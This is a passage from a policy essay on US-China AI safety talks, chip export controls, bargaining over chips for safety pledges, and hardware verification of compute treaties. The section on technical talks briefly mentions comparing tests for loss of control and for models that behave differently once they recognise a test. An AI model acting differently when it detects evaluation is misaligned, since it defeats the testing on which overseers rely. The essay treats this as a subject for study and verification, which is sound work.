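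That uncertainty is also a reason to delay retaliation. "We're having some patience", Zhou said of the American rule. He added that China had many options and might still act, and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Some data centre operators have until 17 February to obtain permission to keep serving Chinese customers, which BIS could grant or refuse. If Beijing had retaliated in November, it would have carried out its threat before learning how strictly Washington meant to enforce the rule. Xi also has his own reasons to avoid a crisis, since he is expected to seek a fourth term at the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027.

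When Beijing retaliates, it has better tools than cancelling AI talks. In 2022 it closed channels that Washington valued, partly because it had few other ways to respond without hurting itself. Since 2025 it has known that stopping rare earth exports can get American officials to negotiate within weeks. Cancelling a meeting on AI incidents would put much less pressure on Washington and make China look careless about a danger that Xi has just said both countries should manage. Retaliating through minerals would leave the dialogue in place, at least formally, but the trade officials who run it would have a larger dispute to deal with first.

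These explanations overlap, and events up to early December are not enough to distinguish them. It is also unclear whether the talks survived. Beijing put off a second round of nuclear talks for months before it announced their suspension in July 2024, so a missed AI session could be a quiet refusal or a scheduling problem. No one can know what Beijing would have offered if the Commerce Department had not issued the rule, or had offered to delay it in return for a commitment to report incidents. The dialogue might have produced the definitions that Yuyuan Tantian described, or Rubio might still have had nothing to announce.

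In the next few months, the trade truce expires on 10 January, the pause on China's minerals ban on 27 January, and the grace period for data centres on 17 February. Congress may also tighten chip controls by law. Its annual defence bill was due to include stricter oversight of chip export licences, tracking of licensed chips and limits on renting restricted chips through the cloud, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in UA.News's *《南华早报》：中国将与美国国会两党接触*. Trump could offer in Miami to suspend a Commerce Department rule, as he suspended the rule on affiliates in Busan, but he could suspend a law on his own only if Congress had written a waiver into it.

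## The proposals for chips and AI safety, and whether their arguments hold

Several American analysts writing about the new AI talks would keep chip controls off the agenda, but they disagree about whether Washington should tighten the controls in the meantime and how much the talks can achieve. Few people in the United States publicly defend trading chips for safety commitments, although that is the most obvious form of linkage. Some researchers in China see American chip policy as evidence of what Washington wants from the talks.

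### Maximum pressure

Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* proposed talks limited to AI safety, alongside a "maximum pressure" campaign to close every loophole in the chip controls. He argued that Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists or criminals misusing AI. He expected them to refuse or break any agreement that limits Chinese AI as long as they think they can catch up and do not fear reprisals for cheating.

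McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and thought much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He thought Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a grave threat and would gain from an agreement that limited it even modestly. He also thought they would be more likely to comply, because Washington could use its superior models to detect cheating and retaliate.

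He does not offer to lift the controls at any stage, whatever Beijing does, so his plan is not issue linkage in Stein's sense. Washington would eventually trade limits on its own AI for limits on China's. It would not have to promise to end the pressure on chips, but Beijing would have another reason to doubt it, because a government that had built a two-year lead would have to slow its own companies for the sake of a rival no longer close to overtaking them. Washington might accept limits that hardly constrained it, but these would probably do little to relieve Beijing's fear of American power.

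McGuire's evidence that Beijing lacks interest in safety comes mainly from the 2024 talks in Geneva and China's record on arms control. He notes that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that China had changed since Geneva. For example, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said that the lab's results resembled Anthropic's.

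Some Chinese concern about AI risks predates the Geneva talks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024. It excluded international declarations to focus on what each country said to its own people and companies. The researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The areas of strongest agreement included ordinary problems such as unreliable systems. The researchers relied on discussion, not a formal measure, to check that they had classified passages consistently. The comparison is reasonable evidence that Chinese regulators and companies had worries of their own, but it doesn't show what Beijing would give up to address them.

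McGuire could accept all of this, since he agrees that both countries want to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors. His argument concerns limits on Chinese development, and China's nuclear record is a fairly close test of it. China has had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States since it exploded its first bomb in 1964, but it has responded with secrecy instead of negotiating limits. A country two years behind in AI might likewise hide its laboratories and work harder to catch up.

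Tighter controls could reduce some dangers without any agreement. A Chinese developer with fewer chips would probably build fewer models capable of serious cyberattacks. But it might also test them less to make up for the delay.

How far the controls would widen the gap is also uncertain. McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and he considers the loopholes a policy choice that Washington can reverse. MacCarthy calls the controls "a policy of the past" that only helps Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones encourage evasion. But MacCarthy also argues that Beijing wants to escape dependence on American chips in any case. If so, easing the controls would not stop its chip programme,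 and tightening them would speed it up only to the extent that Chinese companies still had a choice of supplier.

Another way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another. Chinese developers have done this with American models, and chip controls do not prevent it. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the best Chinese models were about 15% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9% behind in May and 3% behind in October. The gap in scores can shrink while the gap in time stays the same, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

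### Whether an American lead makes serious talks possible

Bessent also believes the talks depend on an American lead. In May he told CNBC that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China had the United States' lead, the news site Domino Theory reported. In November he gave a second reason for staying ahead, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

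An American lead in AI could make Washington or Beijing more willing to talk, and the evidence is better for Washington. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve discussions (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). A president who feared China was about to overtake the United States would probably find such talks harder to defend at home.

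Chinese writers explain Beijing's participation differently. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary by three research assistants at its centre for AI governance, treats Bessent's reference to "two AI superpowers" as an American admission that China had become a peer. Citing Stanford University's AI Index, they note that China leads in patents, publications, robotics and energy infrastructure, while private investment in AI is about 23 times higher in the United States. They argue that Washington agreed to talk because China had nearly caught up. The timing fits this explanation somewhat better than Bessent's claim, since the talks resumed as the gap in benchmark scores was narrowing.

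Alarm over a new AI model may explain the timing better than either account. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos on 7 April the turning point. The company said the model had found previously unknown software weaknesses, withheld it from the public, and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. McGuire had dismissed waiting for a crisis as a gamble on disaster, but Mythos appears to have prompted the two governments to act without a crisis. The American lead may still have contributed, because an American company had built the model and Chinese institutions could not use it to find weaknesses in their own software.

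The Cold War suggests that a lead may help with some agreements more than others. McGuire points out that the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the ban on most nuclear tests came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union was then far behind in long-range missiles, so a weaker power can accept crisis measures. But the Soviet Union then built more missiles, and when talks on limiting them opened in 1969, it had roughly as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States. This is only one case, but it supports Bessent on incident alerts more than McGuire on limits.

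In a May 2026 policy memo, Anthropic gave another argument for a US lead over China. It said that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less testing, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Suppose a company needs three months to test a model properly. It can finish the tests and still release first if its nearest rival is eight months behind, but not if the rival is only one month behind.

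This argument is incomplete, because an American developer's nearest rival is usually another American developer, and a wide lead over China would not stop them from racing one another. Washington could require all of them to test for three months, and a lead over China would make that rule safer, but Trump has so far treated the lead as a reason to avoid new guardrails. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies and has a commercial interest in holding them back, but its argument does not depend on that.

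Triolo objected that Anthropic had not explained how deeper talks on safety could survive harsher controls. According to Domino Theory, he wrote that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition would make technical discussions harder. His objection is partly to the language, which Washington could easily change. The talks resumed under strict controls, so controls do not rule them out. It is harder to know whether Chinese engineers would speak frankly to a government trying to slow their work.

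### Chips in exchange for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, is one of the few prominent people to argue that Washington should consider loosening its export controls in return for an AI safety pact. He made the case in an interview with The Wire China, which Domino Theory quoted, and called the controls "an act of aggression". He argued that Washington should not treat them as non-negotiable, because they had not prevented China from creating powerful AI.

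Mallaby's two claims are in tension, because Beijing would have little reason to make concessions in return for lifting controls that had no effect. The exchange makes sense if the controls delay Chinese companies without stopping them. Washington would then give up a delay it values moderately, and Beijing would gain computing power it values more. But Beijing's treatment of the H20 and the H200 makes it doubtful that it still values imported chips so highly.

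Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal and thinks a grand bargain to end the wider competition is neither realistic nor desirable. His account of China's growing interest in safety suggests a reason not to offer chips. In the earlier bargaining example, Washington did best to propose the safety measure alone once it was about 80% sure that Beijing wanted it anyway. Offering a concession for such a measure would also teach Beijing to hide its interest next time. Mallaby's offer therefore makes more sense for commitments that require a real sacrifice from Beijing, such as inspections, than for shared testing methods.

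The terms of a sale could matter as much as the number of chips. According to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites, the Commerce Department had by May approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in total. The Fudan authors object to Washington's share of the revenue and to the testing requirement, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden back doors. They think Beijing is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market. An offer of more H200s on the same terms might therefore be worth little to Beijing.

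MacCarthy favours relaxing the controls, but he and Schonander do not want Washington to do so in exchange for Chinese concessions. They reject, for instance, trading more powerful chips for Chinese limits on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Washington could follow their advice by easing the controls for commercial reasons, but it would then have less to offer if it later wanted a demanding safety commitment from China.

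### The problem of timing

Trading chips for safety pledges also poses a timing problem, because Beijing can withdraw a pledge at any time, even after Washington has sold chips it cannot recall. If Washington delivered all the chips first, Beijing would have little reason to keep reporting incidents.

Staged deliveries reduce the risk. Suppose country A delivers chips worth 0.5 to country B every year, with no set end date, and reporting incidents lowers B's payoff by 0.2 a year. If B hides its incidents for a year, it gains 0.2 that year, but then deliveries and reporting both stop, so it loses 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in every later year. At a discount factor of 0.5, those later losses add up to 0.3 in today's terms. This is more than the 0.2 B gains by hiding, so B reports.

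Suppose A needs an extra year to discover the breach. Hiding incidents then saves B 0.2 this year and 0.2 next year, which is worth 0.3 today. B's losses start a year later and are worth only 0.15 today, so it hides the incidents. Even with quick detection, B would stop reporting once its own chips had improved so much that a yearly delivery was worth less than 0.4. A schedule with a known last delivery is weaker still, because B has no reason to report after that delivery arrives, so A would hesitate to send the last delivery.

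AI chips suit an open-ended schedule better than most goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a country can't easily stockpile the best chips because they become outdated within months or years. The threat to withhold the next generation can therefore remain effective after any single sale, but it weakens if Chinese manufacturers can make a close substitute.

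Beijing also faces a risk, because it cannot take back an incident report or a testing method after sharing it, and a later American president could stop the chip deliveries, just as Trump ended the sanctions relief for Iran. Exchanging chips and information in small steps would limit what either side could lose at once.

Remote access gives Washington more control. A data centre can close a customer's account within hours, and Ansari considers this one of the methods governments could use now. Operators already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Under the remote access rule, BIS could in principle grant temporary licences in return for safety measures and let the licences lapse after a breach.

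Renting is only partly reversible, however, because a company that trains a model on rented chips can copy it to its own servers before losing access. Beijing might also see little value in access that Washington could end within hours, and rented chips would deepen the dependence that, in MacCarthy's view, Beijing wants to escape. A long notice period, such as six months, would give Chinese companies some security and still let Washington stop later training runs.

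A third option is to sell chips that nearly stop working when their licence expires. Ansari describes a proposed design in which performance falls to 1% of normal. Washington could then partly reverse a sale. But Chinese officials were already suspicious of the H20, and a chip that a foreign government could switch off would confirm their fears. Ansari considers the engineering unfinished and political acceptance speculative, because states would object to foreign control over their computing.

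### Chips as a test of sincerity

Chinese leaders have publicly said the talks should be protected from other disputes. At the September summit, Xi said the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and he called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI, China Daily reported. In Shenzhen, he said the two sides should stop disagreements from escalating when they could not resolve them immediately (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). This position comes close to delinking, although China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over chips the same week.

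The Fudan paper connects the issues more closely, calling chips the most consequential and easily verified "test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. It predicts gradual, technical consultations on particular controls and does not ask Washington to drop all of them at once. It also argues that China will not build critical computing systems on foreign supplies that it considers insecure. These views are not official policy, but they show how chips can affect the talks even if no Chinese negotiator asks for them. If Beijing takes each new control as evidence that Washington wants to hold China back, it will trust American safety proposals less.

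Chip policy, though, is ambiguous evidence of a government's sincerity about AI safety. A government that feared dangerous AI might restrict chips for that reason. But Chinese critics can reply that Washington restricts China's developers while encouraging its own, which looks more like competition than caution. Washington could answer them more convincingly if it also applied demanding safety rules to American companies.

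Some Chinese scholars doubt that good relations between the leaders will settle the matter. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but told NDTV that it would not change Washington's fundamental choice to compete with China. If officials in Beijing agree, they have reason to continue the talks while building a domestic chip industry.

### Technical talks with chips off the table

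MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the safety talks from becoming a negotiation, so they propose frequent meetings between technical experts from the two governments. The experts would first discuss cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage power grids or other critical systems. They would compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping them inside safe environments. Any talks on export controls would be separate.

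The proposal for "parallel" safety measures takes the word from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would adopt measures it considered useful, whether or not the other did the same. The proposal cites the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model, on the view that each side already meant to keep humans in charge. Because neither government would offer concessions in exchange for the other's measures, neither would gain by pretending to need them.

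At a Brookings event that China Daily reported in October, Sheehan said experts could, for example, compare tests for loss of control, as well as ways of studying models that behave differently once they recognise a test. Chan suggested starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable framework because the two sides saw the risks differently and lacked the necessary data.

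Even modest exchanges can reveal sensitive information. Singer would not let either side explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialised biological knowledge that goes into them. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said, according to Chow, that the talks would give Washington a view of China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and mentioned exploiting those vulnerabilities as well as understanding them. Washington would do better not to emphasise this argument in Beijing, since it gives Chinese officials a reason to keep their best engineers out of the talks.

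Washington cannot keep chips and AI safety apart on its own, because it can't stop Chinese delegates from raising chips or leaving if it refuses to discuss them. Kerry could not keep his climate talks separate from the dispute over Taiwan. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the trouble in Geneva partly on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats, and they want both sides to send technical experts as well as senior officials. That would help if the Chinese diplomats raised chips because they had nothing technical to say, but if they were following instructions, Chinese engineers would be given the same ones.

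A better defence of parallel action is that a walkout would destroy relatively little. If Chinese experts learned a useful way of detecting deceptive models in March, they could keep using it after Beijing cancelled a meeting in June. Domestic climate policy similarly survived the suspension of climate talks in 2022. Beijing would also gain less leverage from a walkout, because Washington would still have its own safety measures.

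An incident channel fits this approach less well. A government that reports an accident takes a risk partly because it expects warnings in return, and if one side stops reporting, the other will be tempted to stop too. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for a possible commitment to contact each other about urgent events, which goes beyond independent action. The approach also cannot produce a cap on training, since neither country would limit its most powerful models without assurance that the other was doing the same.

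McGuire agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander, who wrote for Brookings, that the talks should exclude chips. But McGuire hopes that pressure will eventually make Beijing accept limits, while MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to aim even for shared norms. Their modest plan could go ahead under either tight or loose export controls. Repeated tightening would still put it at risk, because the experts on both sides work for governments that can order them to stay away.

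### Chip access as part of verifying an agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes linking chips to safety without relying on bargaining advantage. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, countries that produce advanced chips or their essential inputs would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that did not follow common safety rules. An International AI Agency would set the rules and check compliance. A country that broke the rules would lose access to new chips but could regain it by complying again.

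Belfield modelled his proposed agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards on nuclear exports. Its rules would require companies to tell their governments about very large training runs, protect their models from theft and submit them to independent tests. The agreement would cover only the most advanced chips, which he estimates make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

This link is substantive, because chip counts show whether a secret training run is possible. Suppose a treaty requires governments to report any run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that Belfield discusses. An H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so a run at the threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. If inspectors could account for all but 10,000 of a country's chips, a secret run on the missing ones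 would take about 290 days. With only 1,000 missing, it would take almost eight years.

Inspectors would not have to find every chip, but they could safely miss fewer as developers learn to do more with less computing power. If a new method halved the calculations needed for a given ability, the 10,000 missing chips could train a model with that ability in 145 days. Developers can also evade a limit on training by distilling a large model into a smaller one, or by spreading the work over several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though those models are far smaller than the leading ones.

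Belfield would start with a registry in which six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, recorded each transfer of an advanced chip. Auditors would then check a random sample, and manufacturers would later build security features into the chips. He would make access depend on compliance only in the last phase. In a preprint, Ansari (2026) used published research to assess 20 hardware methods of this kind. The table gives the ratings for the methods most relevant to a treaty.

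| What inspectors want to know or do | Method | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out where a chip is | Time the chip's reply to a coded signal | Near term in software | A state might build equipment to fool it |
| Find out who holds it | Registry of chips, checked against customs records | Registry near term; customs records now | Smuggling, and chips made outside the system |
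| Spot a large data centre at work | Measure power use and heat | Now, for rough detection | Climate simulations and other heavy computing can look similar |
| Measure how much computing it has done | Tamper-resistant counter inside the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Check what a developer trained | Cryptographic record of the training run | Needs research | Methods are not yet secure and efficient enough |
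| Stop a forbidden run | Chip that needs a renewable licence | Needs research | States may refuse a foreign off-switch |

Physical inspections are also possible now, though they take many people and cannot be continuous. Location checks measure how quickly a chip answers a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip in Shanghai cannot answer a server in Singapore as quickly as a chip in Singapore can. These checks look fairly cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

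The two governments could therefore already exchange chip counts, watch for undeclared data centres and inspect known ones, if they agreed to let inspectors in. They could not yet reliably measure how much training each chip had done. Ansari cites an estimate that counters able to withstand tampering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. McGuire hopes that superior AI models would expose cheating, but even a very capable model would need data about chips, power or buildings to analyse.

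A country can also take apart a chip in its possession. Ansari thinks a state-backed laboratory could defeat the protections on individual chips but would struggle to do it for thousands. A treaty would need chips on which tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors use seals for the same purpose. It would be more dangerous if a state hid a weakness in the design or at the factory, because that could affect a whole production run.

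Belfield thought in 2024 that an agency of American allies without China was more likely than one that included it, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and American fears of espionage. He argued that his agreement would still be less hostile than the existing controls, since it would give China a way to regain access to chips. But Beijing would have to satisfy rules written largely by its rivals. The Fudan authors already object to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain, and some countries have long criticised the Non-Proliferation Treaty for dividing the world into permanent haves and have-nots.

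Joint control might answer part of this objection. Ansari reviews proposals to publish the designs of the security parts so any government could check them for back doors, and to require several governments to approve a licence or a shutdown. No one has built such a system or worked out what would happen if one government refused to respond. A Chinese veto would protect China from an American shutdown but would also let Beijing block action against its own violations.

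Belfield's registry would also not cover the chips that Huawei makes in China. In 2024 he expected a Chinese substitute to be years if not decades away. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers can impose such checks is getting shorter. According to the Fudan authors, Chinese suppliers accounted for more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025. If Huawei's chips can support the largest training runs by the time tamper-resistant counters are ready, a treaty will need Beijing's consent to put those counters in Huawei's chips too.
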